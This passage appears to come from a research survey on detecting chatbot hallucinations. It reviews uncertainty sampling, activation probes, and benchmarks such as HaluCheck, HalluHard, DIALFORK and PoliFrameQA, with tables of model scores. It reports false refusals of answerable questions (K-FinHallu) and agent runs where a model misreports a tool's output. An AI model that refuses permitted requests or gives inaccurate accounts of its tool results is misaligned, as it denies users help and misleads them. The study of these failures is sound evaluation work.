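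Comparing repeated samples does not reliably detect errors that a model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) drew 15 samples for each question that a model had answered wrongly, and separated the errors that recurred every time from those that varied. For four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, which is no better than guessing. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so the errors that sampling misses were a larger share of their total. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets are wrong.

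Asking a different model the same question helps reveal errors that one model repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. If one chatbot always answers 2005 and another always answers 2006, the evaluator knows to check. Two models trained on much the same web pages could still share a popular misconception.

### Different answers that are all right

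Sampling can also flag correct answers as errors. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) includes the request "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Three answers of "Royalists" and two of "Parliamentarians" would have an entropy of 0.67 nats, although every answer is correct. With N equally likely valid answers, entropy approaches ln N, so it rises with the number of valid answers.

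The study tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models, using 539 questions in three versions that had one correct answer, had several, or were too vague to answer. When questions had several correct answers instead of one, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.85 to 0.65 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.73 to 0.62 for GPT-4.1. Asking GPT-4.1 for the probability that it was right gave an AUROC of 0.92 with one correct answer but 0.63 with several. For two of the smaller models, a few measures improved slightly with several correct answers, perhaps because those models had learned only one of the valid answers and kept repeating it.

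Vague questions had the reverse effect. The models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time and usually repeated a single interpretation, which made them look certain. A limited test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using only measures that don't need token probabilities, found a similar decline when questions were vague or had several answers.

Many questions in conversation have several good answers. A chatbot asked several times why Pluto is no longer a planet might start one reply with the need to clear its orbit, another with the discovery of Eris, and a third with the 2006 vote. None of these replies entails the others, although all are good answers. Farquhar and colleagues had the same problem with biographies, where one sample might describe a person's family and the next their profession. They split each biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer,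 and sampled new answers to those narrower questions. Applied to the Pluto reply, this method would ask for the year and the city of the vote separately and leave out comments such as "I still find that strange!"

### Reading a model's activations

Sampling treats the chatbot as a sealed box. An evaluator with access to the model itself can also examine its *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. A *probe* is a small classifier that estimates from those numbers whether a token is part of an error. Obeso and colleagues use

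p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations for one token at a chosen layer, w is a list of weights learned in training, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

The training data for the probes came from long answers by five open models. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, marked each name, date or citation in the answers as supported or not. Every token in a marked phrase gets the same label, although in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last token may be wrong. Training therefore starts by using the scores of all the tokens and gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each phrase. When a probe is in use, the highest token score in a phrase is also the score for the whole phrase.

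On long factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted for long text. Adding small trainable components to the model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. Probes also need no extra samples and can flag a suspect date while the chatbot is still writing the sentence.

The probes are less useful when errors are rare. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of correct items, the best probe found 72% of the incorrect ones. In a reply with 100 names and dates, five of them wrong, it would flag about four of the errors and nine or ten correct items. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a probe's score got too high, but reducing errors meaningfully this way also lost about half of the correct answers. The probes might do better with more accurately labelled training data, since the automatic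 labelling found only 81% of errors planted in a test and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged items.

The probes may also miss an error that wrongly connects real things. For example, "Astronomers discovered Eris at the Prague meeting" is false, even though Eris and the meeting both exist.

Someone using a closed chatbot can't see its activations, but can pass its replies through an open model that has a probe. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, most probes' AUROC fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 on another model's text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses this approach to check replies against a supplied text. The probes' F1 score was 0.76 overall but only about 0.40 for two chatbots that hallucinated in roughly 10% of their replies.

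Complex probes seem to detect errors little better than simple ones. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.952 for logistic regression on paired true and false examples from models of about 7 billion parameters. Removing a single direction from the activations reduced detection to chance. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also reports almost no gain from more complex probes, with scores of 0.90 to 0.93 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

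It is less clear what the probes detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether the result is true. That would explain why probes, too, have trouble with repeated errors, which a model may recall as readily as a fact. In Tan and colleagues' tests, probes scored 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors but 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated ones. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the scores on repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tried to correct errors by using the probes' signal to steer the model's activations, but found no improvement.

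### HaluCheck

The easiest check to set up is to give the reply to a language model and ask what is wrong with it. Without a source, the model can rely only on its learned knowledge. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works and introduces HaluCheck, a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of sound and faulty examples in English and Chinese.

Natural errors are infrequent and expensive to label, so the team planted its own, although planted errors may differ from natural ones. They took passages from Wikipedia and material from question-answering datasets, and had three open models change selected details. They kept an example only if all three models rated it highly. Since they also kept the original wording, they knew exactly where each error was and what should have been there. Their planted errors follow three patterns, which they chose after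 studying where language models go wrong:

- **Misattribution** gives one person, organisation or place a fact that belongs to another, such as saying that NASA reclassified Pluto.
- **Numerical deviation** changes a number, date or ratio, such as 2006 to 2005.
- **Detail invention** adds something plausible that never existed, such as a televised debate on the eve of the vote.

Each altered text belongs to one of three tiers. In an *obvious* example, an Israeli music duo formed in 2010 becomes a Norwegian one formed in 1985. In a *moderate* one, an Indian actress becomes Bangladeshi. A *subtle* one shortens a song's chart run from 29 weeks to 28 and adds a false magazine citation. The tiers were a poor guide to difficulty, as models flagged an average of 88% of the obvious examples, 77% of the moderate ones and 82% of the subtle ones. Invented details such as the false citation may have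 made some subtle examples easier to detect.

A model could answer that a text contained a hallucination, that it did not, or that it was uncertain. "Uncertain" earned half a point:

accuracy = (correct verdicts + 0.5 × uncertain verdicts) ÷ all verdicts

Models that flagged a text also had to copy out the faulty words and correct them. The table's figures are percentages, except the scores for locating errors, which are F1 scores out of 100. The correction rate covers only errors that the model had located.

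| Model | Accuracy, English text | "Uncertain", English text | Locating errors, English | Correcting errors, English | Accuracy, Chinese text | Accuracy, English agent runs | Accuracy, Chinese agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 | 17 | 73 | 86 | 84 | 72 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82 | 1 | 60 | 73 | 78 | 72 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72 | 9 | 47 | 65 | 69 | 66 | 50 |
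| GPT-5.4 | 71 | 16 | 43 | 64 | 63 | 72 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71 | 5 | 38 | 44 | 71 | 68 | 52 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65 | 56 | 43 | 57 | 63 | 71 | 51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64 | 16 | 25 | 40 | 60 | 71 | 46 |
| HY3-Preview | 62 | 23 | 37 | 50 | 63 | 66 | 50 |
| Qwen3-235B | 62 | 27 | 28 | 40 | 63 | 70 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 2 | 24 | 21 | 53 | 53 | 50 |

The other four of the 14 models were smaller versions of Qwen3. Their accuracy on Chinese text was 53% to 60%. They located English errors with F1 scores of 20 to 27 and corrected 15% to 33% of the errors they located.

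Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly did best on altered text, while most other models scored between 50% and about 70%. Always answering "uncertain" would score 50%, and several models did little better than that. Locating an error was harder than detecting that there was one. The models range from 2024 releases to GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4 from 2026, and none are from Anthropic, so the scores don't establish the limits of newer systems.

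The half credit makes some models hard to compare. GPT-5 Mini had an accuracy of 65%, compared with 82% for Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5 Mini declined to judge more than half of the English texts. When it gave a verdict, it was right about 84% of the time, slightly more often than Gemini 3 Flash. An evaluator who can send uncertain cases to a person might prefer GPT-5 Mini.

### Invented subjects and agent runs

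Another part of HaluCheck contains encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that don't exist, such as the Order of Selvath, an ancient sect in the Kingdom of Virell. The score is the share of descriptions that a model flags, with half credit again for "uncertain". Gemini 3.1 Pro never accepted a description as genuine, but it scored only 53% in English because it called 93% of them uncertain and flagged the other 7%. GPT-5 Mini scored 97% by flagging nearly all of them.

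A model can also score well here by flagging everything as suspect, since this part has no genuine descriptions. Qwen3-8B scored 96% on invented subjects in English but only 54% on the English texts that mixed accurate and altered passages. Gemini 3.1 Pro's caution seems sensible by comparison, because a model cannot easily tell an invented sect from a real but obscure one without looking it up.

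HaluCheck also covers *agents*, models that plan a task and use tools such as search engines or databases to carry it out. Qiu and colleagues took records of real agent runs, planted an error in one turn, and changed the later turns to fit. In a planning error, the agent adds an unsupported assumption. In a tool-use error, it uses the wrong tool name or input. In a perception error, it misreports what a tool returned, as in one case where a database gives an author's ID as 5 and the agent reports it as 8.

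All the evidence is in the conversation, so the task tests faithfulness rather than learned knowledge. The best accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, and models almost never expressed uncertainty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored exactly 50% on the balanced Chinese set, the same as if it had given every run the same verdict. The data may explain some of the difficulty, since human reviewers accepted only 84% of the planted changes they checked in the Chinese runs, compared with 92% in the English ones. Planning errors were the hardest to notice. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the turn where the error began in 76% of the English runs it correctly flagged.

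### Reasoning, web search and further training

Qiu and colleagues tried three ways of improving detection. One was to let the Qwen3 models reason step by step before answering, which helped them locate and correct errors in altered text. For example, one passage linked Samsung TV Plus to the webOS operating system, and the written reasoning included the fact that webOS belongs to LG, while Samsung uses Tizen. On invented subjects, reasoning made the models more likely to give a definite verdict. But reasoning can only draw on what a model has already learned.

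Adding web search results generally helped more than reasoning did. Weaker models gained the most, but even with search they could still do worse than the best models without it, partly because they made poor use of incomplete or irrelevant results. With search, however, the evaluator is again checking claims against outside evidence.

Further training had the least dependable effect. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on sets of 5,000 examples from HaluCheck, and both improved on its test questions, none of which were in the training sets. On other benchmarks, they improved at checking Chinese text but got worse at checking English text and agent runs. Das and colleagues' detectors had a similar problem after training on swapped names. An evaluator who trains a detector on planted errors should therefore test it on replies from the chatbot it will check before relying on it.

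## Following errors through a long conversation

If a chatbot tells a user that the IAU voted to reclassify Pluto in 2005, the mistake can affect the rest of the conversation. Suppose the user asks how long after the discovery of Eris the vote took place. The chatbot answers that both happened in the same year, which fits its first reply but is false. It then says that Pluto was a planet for 75 years after its discovery in 1930, when the correct figure is 76. When the user asks again for the year of the vote, it answers 2006. Finally, the user asks why NASA held the vote, and the chatbot explains NASA's reasons, even though the IAU held it.

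An evaluator who checks the five replies separately against outside evidence will find errors in four of them, three from the wrong year and one from the user's false premise. The remaining reply gives the right year but contradicts the first reply, which only someone who reads both will notice. That is why VISTA keeps earlier claims as evidence, and why HaluCheck requires models to find the turn where an agent's error began.

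### Rates per turn and per conversation

A chatbot's error rate depends on whether the evaluator counts turns or conversations. If every turn has the same probability p of containing an error, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n turns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a chatbot makes errors in 10% of its turns, a five-turn conversation has a 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% chance of containing at least one, and a 20-turn conversation has an 88% chance. An evaluator could truthfully report an error rate of 10% by counting turns, or 41% by counting five-turn conversations.

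Errors in a real conversation are often correlated. An obscure subject makes every reply harder to get right, and a wrong answer becomes part of the text the model uses to write its next reply. An error rate of 10% per turn could mean that 10% of five-turn conversations have an error in every turn, or that 50% of them have exactly one error.

Suppose a chatbot makes errors in 5% of turns until its first mistake and in 30% of turns after that. In five-turn conversations, its error rate rises from 5% in the first turn to almost 10% in the fifth, with an average of 7.4%. If errors were independent, that average would produce at least one error in 32% of conversations. The true figure is 23%, because the errors cluster in fewer conversations, and users who get one wrong answer are more likely to get another than independence would predict. It is best to report both the error rate per turn and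 the share of conversations with an error, along with the length of the conversations.

### DiaHalu and the temporal-graph detector

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *DiaHalu*, an early benchmark for whole conversations, by having two copies of the same model, either ChatGPT 3.5 or GPT-4, talk to each other for six to ten rounds. The conversations covered four domains: questions about knowledge, practical tasks such as finding a bus route, casual chat between invented characters, and school mathematics. In the first two domains, one copy played the user. People rewrote any of its messages that didn't sound human, and the models then generated the conversation again. The chatbot's errors therefore arose naturally, although its user was partly artificial.

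Researchers in linguistics and language processing labelled the 1,103 conversations using five types of error:

- **Non-factual:** a statement conflicts with the facts of the world.
- **Incoherence:** a reply contradicts the user's input, the earlier conversation or itself.
- **Irrelevance:** a reply brings in something unrelated to the topic.
- **Overreliance:** the model trusts the conversation too much and answers something unanswerable.
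- **Reasoning error:** the model makes any kind of mistake in a mathematical conversation.

Researchers found hallucination in 43% of the conversations they examined, ranging from 36% for practical tasks to 50% for mathematics. If errors were independent, a rate of about 8% per round would produce the overall figure.

Of the detectors that Chen and colleagues tested without extra help, GPT-4 did best, but it found only 38% of the faulty conversations. About three quarters of the conversations it flagged were faulty, which gave it an F1 score of 50. Asking it to reason step by step raised the score to 53. ChatGPT 3.5 found just 3% of the faulty conversations. These are old models, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they also show why F1 scores need a baseline, since a detector that flagged every conversation would have scored 60.

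That baseline matters for a later detector, which *Temporal Graph Network* (Rathore, Aneesh and Singh, 2026) tests on DiaHalu. The method turns a conversation into a graph, with one point for each turn. It links consecutive turns, as well as turns that mention the same person, place or thing, however far apart they are. A neural network passes information along the links, gives more weight to the turns that seem most important, and classifies the whole conversation as sound or as having one of the five types of error.

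Rathore and colleagues describe the improvement over existing methods as slight. The best version correctly classified 62% of conversations as faulty or sound, compared with 43% for an earlier graph-based detector. But the earlier detector would have scored almost exactly the same by flagging every conversation. Calling every conversation sound would have been right about 57% of the time, so the real gain is closer to five percentage points. The new detector's F1 score was 58, slightly below the earlier detector's 60.

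The standard version, which uses both kinds of link, was also weakest on incoherence and irrelevance, the errors for which a graph should be most useful. Its F1 scores were 2 for incoherence and 0 for irrelevance, compared with 66 for reasoning errors. DiaHalu contains few examples of either incoherence or irrelevance, which limits the training and makes those two scores less reliable.

### Accepting a false premise

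In one DiaHalu conversation that the graph detector wrongly passed, the user begins by asking about Chen Li of Harvard University, a professor who doesn't exist. The chatbot calls him a renowned bioengineer and, when asked about his work, credits him with new biomaterials for tissue engineering. Each reply is consistent with the one before, so a check for contradictions would find nothing wrong. The evaluator has to check the user's premise as well as the chatbot's claims.

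A false premise can cause trouble in a single question too. In *HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark of questions in Arabic, questions with false presuppositions led every model to hallucinate. Conversation adds the risk that the model will treat its own acceptance of the premise as support for the next answer. (Agreement with a user's political views is a related problem, but it can affect which true facts a chatbot selects.)

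Models can also be too reluctant to answer. *K-FinHallu* (2026) tests detectors on multi-turn conversations about Korean finance in which the chatbot retrieves documents. To see which errors occur naturally, the study had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 404 replies, and classed 282 of the 808 as hallucinations. Of GPT-4o's 214 faulty replies, 186 were false refusals, while 44 of Gemini's 68 were false acceptances. An instruction to challenge the user more often might therefore help Gemini but make GPT-4o worse. Counting false refusals as hallucinations also greatly affects the comparison, since only 28 of GPT-4o's replies had other faults.

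### Clean and self-written histories

One way to test whether errors build up is to change the conversation history and see what happens to the next reply. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024) did this in *HalluDial* with 4,094 conversations from FaithDial, the repaired version of Wizard of Wikipedia.

They first used the conversations to build a dataset. For *spontaneous* errors, five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, wrote replies to all 18,357 user turns, and GPT-4 labelled any hallucinations. For *induced* errors, GPT-4 deliberately wrote one factual error and one faithfulness error for each turn. With FaithDial's own replies added, the dataset contains 146,856 examples.

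Luo and colleagues then trained a detector called HalluJudge, based on Llama 2 7B, on 60% of the data. On the rest, its F1 score averaged 85 across faulty and sound replies, compared with 80 for the best version of GPT-4. That comparison favours HalluJudge, because GPT-4 had written or labelled most of the examples, including those used to train HalluJudge. Most of the models they tested were also better at detecting induced errors than spontaneous ones, so a high score on the combined data may overstate how well a detector detects spontaneous errors.

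In the history experiment, each model continued the conversations twice, once with error-free earlier replies and once with its own. Ten of the 11 models had slightly lower error rates with their own replies, and the other had the same rate. GPT-4o's rate fell from 2.8% of turns to 2.5%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.9% to 6.7%. If earlier errors led to more errors, the rates should have been higher with the models' own replies.

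Each turn came with its own grounding text, which probably explains why earlier errors did so little harm. A model given the right passage has little need to rely on its previous answer. The rates per conversation support this explanation. With clean histories, GPT-4o's rate per turn would produce errors in 11.8% of conversations if errors were independent, and HalluJudge found them in 11.7%. The expected and observed rates were similarly close with self-written histories.

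However, HalluJudge may have missed many errors. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 24% of the replies that the five models wrote for the dataset, but HalluJudge's rates averaged only 6% when the same models continued the same conversations with clean histories. Either GPT-4 flagged too many replies or HalluJudge flagged too few, so the small differences between histories are uncertain. The models are also from 2023 and 2024.

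### HalluHard

Chatbots often have no grounding text to work from. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a benchmark of the same name that gives models difficult questions without any such text and requires them to cite sources for their factual claims.

The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question concerns a mechanic on trial for assault. A witness wants to testify that, the night before the crime, the mechanic said he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away, and the model must decide whether the court can hear this. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

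A judge model checks the replies on law, research and medicine in four steps:

1. It extracts claims that have a citation.
2. It searches the web up to five times per claim, stopping when it has enough evidence.
3. It opens web pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether the source supports the claim.

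A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either part of the last step, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of these three fields and checked up to five claims per reply. For programming, the judge assesses the whole reply and fails it if it contains an invented package, a false installation command or a function that doesn't exist.

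The table gives the percentages for some of the models:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
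| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| GLM-4.7, reasoning version | 67.7 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 59.2 | 77.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 61.8 | 80.1 |

Web search made the largest difference in research and medicine. With it, GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse in law, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in programming. More reasoning had mixed effects. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46% with no reasoning to 26% at the highest setting, but it was higher at the medium setting than at the low one. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 45% and 46% at every setting.

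The average combines rates per claim in three fields with a rate per reply in the fourth, so the 30% figure for Opus 4.5 with web search doesn't mean that 30% of its replies or conversations contained an error. The share of conversations with an error was probably much higher. If 30% of claims failed independently, a conversation with 15 checked claims would almost certainly contain at least one failure.

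The rates also don't measure how many claims are false. A true claim fails if the model attributes it to the wrong source, and a claim also fails if its source supports only part of it. A model that must name an exact source from memory will often get the source wrong even when it has the facts right.

These models came out between August and December 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to current systems. GPT-5.2 without reasoning averaged 59%, compared with 72% for GPT-5 four months earlier, and newer models may well have improved further.

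### A real citation that doesn't support the claim

Suppose a reply claims that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cites the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists and the citation is correct, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Someone who checked only that the paper was real would accept a claim that the paper contradicts.

Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions:

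| Model | Source does not exist as cited | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

A claim whose source can't be verified also fails the second test, so subtracting the first column from the second gives the approximate share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. Web search mostly eliminated invented references, but with it this share was still about 23% for Opus 4.5 and 45% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

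Some of the difference between the two models may come from the sources they chose. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from the search results. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by citing sources that are easier to read, even if a specialist would prefer the original paper.

The judge's verdicts on whether a source supports a claim are less reliable than its verdicts on whether the source exists. Two postgraduates labelled more than 120 claims from ten research replies, which took about ten hours. The judge matched their consensus on 97% of verdicts about existence and 88% of verdicts about support. SAFE, which uses only the short extracts in search results, matched it on 82% of verdicts about support. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a human reviewer accepted 86% of the judge's verdicts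 about support.

Many disagreements concerned how strict to be. The judge rejected one citation because it gave an article's last page as 644 instead of 645, while a human reviewer accepted it. In other cases, the judge required the source to contain a claim's exact terms, even though it expressed the same idea in different words. The two postgraduates disagreed with each other over similar cases. Differences of a few percentage points between models are therefore not very meaningful.

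### Why later turns are worse

Hallucination rates in law, research and medicine rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, and they often saw false citations repeated in later turns. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references, or about 20%, while Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, or about 4%.

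These repetitions are good evidence that errors carry over, but they probably explain only part of the rise, because most of the incorrect references were never repeated. The questions also change as a conversation goes on. The model playing the user must ask something specific that follows from the previous answer, and answering a specific question often requires a more obscure fact.

Even without a conversation, models tended to give wrong answers about real but little-known artworks and papers in a separate test of 350 short questions. They were more likely to decline to answer when the artwork or paper was invented. Fan and colleagues suggest that little-known works appear in the training data just enough to encourage a guess.

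In programming, hallucination rates fell over the three turns. Those conversations usually began with a request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function or handling one unusual case, which gave the models fewer opportunities to invent details. So the kind of question can outweigh any build-up of errors. To separate the two effects, researchers could correct the first reply in half of the conversations and then ask the same follow-up questions in all of them. HalluDial's history experiment came close to this but gave the models a grounding text at every turn.

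### True statements and a faulty procedure

A conversation can also go wrong without any false statement. A chatbot that books appointments has to ask certain questions in a sensible order, and it can fail by skipping one. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues call this *procedural hallucination* in *DIALFORK*, a benchmark from October 2026. Procedural *fault* is a clearer name, because a chatbot can skip a question without saying anything unsupported.

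They describe a chatbot's intended procedure as (S, A, δ, O). S is the set of stages in the conversation, A is the set of actions available to the chatbot, δ is the rule for moving from one stage to the next, and O is the goal. In their example, Mark wants to view an apartment and has just given his name, so the chatbot should now ask which apartment he wants to see. It can go wrong in four ways:

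| Fault | What changes | What the chatbot does next |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong workflow | It follows a valid procedure for another task (S, A and δ change) | Starts an apartment search and asks about Mark's budget |
| Wrong step | It skips, repeats or reorders steps (δ changes) | Announces that the viewing is booked |
| Replaced goal | It pursues a different aim (O changes) | Suggests co-living instead |
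| Conflicting goals | It keeps the original aim but adds a competing one (O changes in part) | Asks Mark to confirm his name |

Three of these replies are questions or suggestions, so a fact-checker would have nothing to check. But if no booking exists, the announcement about the viewing is false as well as premature. Some procedural faults are therefore also ordinary hallucinations.

To build the benchmark, Burdisso and colleagues took instructions for 24 tasks from STAR, a collection of conversations in which people played both the user and the system. Two copies of Gemma 4 31B, an open model, followed those instructions and produced 2,134 sound conversations. The researchers then *forked* each conversation, which means they ran it again with the same random seed, reproducing its opening almost word for word, and gave the chatbot a faulty instruction partway through.

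For a conversation with T chatbot turns, the four forks begin at turn

1 + round((k − 1) × T ÷ 4), for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4

In a conversation with eight chatbot turns, the faults would begin at turns 1, 3, 5 and 7. Four fault types at four positions give 16 forks per conversation, for a total of 36,278 conversations including the originals. An early fork affects more of the conversation than a late one, so the method also produces a ranking from most to least faulty.

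Thirty volunteers judged 428 of the conversations. Before learning how the researchers had made them, the volunteers rated how well each conversation followed its procedure on a scale of 0 to 100. Excluding conflicting goals, the average was 14 for the earliest forks, 58 for the latest and 94 for sound conversations. Once the volunteers knew the faulty instruction, they confirmed its effect in 91% of forks, and wrongly confirmed an instruction's effect in 8% of sound control conversations. They placed the start of the fault within one chatbot turn of the true position in 77% of cases. People can therefore see the planted faults, but the study doesn't show how often deployed chatbots make them.

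### Measuring departures from a procedure

Burdisso and colleagues propose two measures of how far conversations depart from a procedure. One of them, FlowKL, compares sets of conversations, such as a company's records from before and after it updates its chatbot. It groups turns by their function, counts how often one kind of turn follows another in the sound conversations, and calculates how well each conversation fits that pattern. It then compares the results for the two sets. FlowKL ranked the forks well, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. Two existing measures did about equally well.

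FlowScore compares two individual conversations by matching each turn with the most similar turn in the other one:

P = average similarity of each turn in the first conversation to its best match in the second

R = the same average in the other direction

distance = 1 − 2PR ÷ (P + R)

FlowScore's average τ was between 0.81 and 0.85, depending on which model converted the turns to numbers. Comparing whole conversations by overall similarity gave 0.52 to 0.75, because a forked conversation still covers much the same subject as the original. But FlowScore, as tested, ignores the order of turns, so two conversations with the same turns in a different order would have a distance of zero. It could therefore miss a chatbot that asks for payment before giving the price.

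Neither measure locates the fault. For that, the researchers built a detector that learns from sound conversations which kinds of turn usually follow the previous two. It monitors a conversation as it happens and flags the first turn that seems too improbable. They compared it with open language models that received the complete conversation, with or without a description of the correct procedure:

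| Method | Average distance from the true turn | Faulty conversations flagged | Sound conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-turn detector | 1.9 turns | 95% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.5 turns | 81% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with the procedure | 1.8 turns | 94% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.9 turns | 73% | 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B with the procedure | 2.1 turns | 93% | 30% |
| Always choosing the first turn | 5.6 turns | 100% | 100% |

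Without the procedure, the language models located faults little better than a rule that always chose the first turn, and some did worse. A model can't easily identify a missing step without knowing the steps. The improbable-turn detector had learned the usual steps from other conversations about the same tasks, generated by the same model. Faults would be harder for it to locate in conversations with real customers and a different chatbot. It was also much worse at locating conflicting goals, where an extra request to confirm a name can look normal until it happens again. Its average distance from the fault was 3.9 turns for conflicting goals, compared with 0.9 to 1.6 for the other three faults.

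False alarms could be a serious problem in everyday use. If 5 of every 100 conversations had a procedural fault, the improbable-turn detector would flag nearly all 5, but also about 15 of the 95 sound ones. A reviewer checking past conversations could tolerate these false alarms, but a system that interrupted the chatbot at every alarm would disrupt about three sound conversations for each faulty one it caught.

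## Measuring one-sided selection of true facts

A reply about City X's minimum wage can report the 20% rise in earnings, leave out the businesses that moved, and still pass every fact-check, because a fact-check covers only the claims the reply makes.

To find the omission, an evaluator has to compare the reply with something else the chatbot could have said, such as another account of the same events, its answer to the opposite request, or its answer to a different user.

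### Three outlets on one event

News researchers started by comparing different accounts of the same event. To build BASIL, the dataset for their 2019 study of news bias, Fan and colleagues chose 100 events from 2010 to 2019 and collected three articles about each one, from Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Huffington Post*. Annotators read the three articles together without knowing which outlet had published each, and marked every passage likely to affect a reader's feelings about the main people or groups in the story.

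Annotators marked 1,727 passages, of which 72% showed informational bias and the rest lexical bias. In one story, Democratic presidential candidates demanded the release of special counsel Robert Mueller's report. Fox added that several had used petitions to collect supporters' email addresses. That detail would be unremarkable in an article about campaigning, but here it makes the candidates look self-serving. Nearly half of the informational bias was inside quotations, where an outlet can use someone else's words to express its own opinion.

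The annotators often disagreed. Two people labelled each set of articles, and before they discussed their labels, the passages they had marked as informational overlapped with an F1 score of only 0.34. Some had marked plain statements about policies they disliked as negative bias. For example, a liberal annotator might mark the statement that a politician supported an anti-abortion law. They also disagreed about whether a detail was useful background or a distraction.

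To settle those cases, they checked the other two articles. If either included the same detail, it was probably relevant. This rule is sensible but can fail, because two outlets may include the same irrelevant detail, and an outlet with a scoop will have relevant details that the others lack. The check also can't detect a fact that all three articles omit.

### How PoliFrameQA sorts the facts

Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of comparison to retrieval-augmented generation in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*. Their benchmark, PoliFrameQA, which was new in November 2026, has 1,907 questions about US political news, each with a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning article on the same story. The labels come from AllSides, a service that rates news outlets, and "centre" means that a position is between the other two, not that it is unbiased.

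The method has six steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes a question, and a second check keeps it only if each article can answer it alone.
2. GPT-4o-mini answers the question three times, using one article each time.
3. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, splits these reference answers into claims, which the study calls facts.
4. GPT-4o-mini compares the facts across the three answers. A fact that appears in more than one is *shared*, and the others are *stance-specific*.
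5. A detector judges whether each stance-specific fact is biased or neutral, given what the other two answers contain.
6. The model under test receives the question and all three articles and writes one answer, which the evaluator splits into facts and matches against the reference facts.

The check in the first step matters because an article that couldn't answer the question would leave gaps unrelated to selection. The check removed more than a third of the 3,066 sets of articles. The remaining sets produced about 47,000 shared facts, 19,200 neutral stance-specific facts and 5,200 biased ones.

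Three scores describe the final answer. The *neutral pool* contains the shared facts and the neutral stance-specific facts, without duplicates.

Coverage = facts from the neutral pool in the answer ÷ all facts in the neutral pool

BiasRatio = biased reference facts in the answer ÷ all facts in the answer

SBias for one side = that side's biased facts in the answer ÷ all of that side's biased facts

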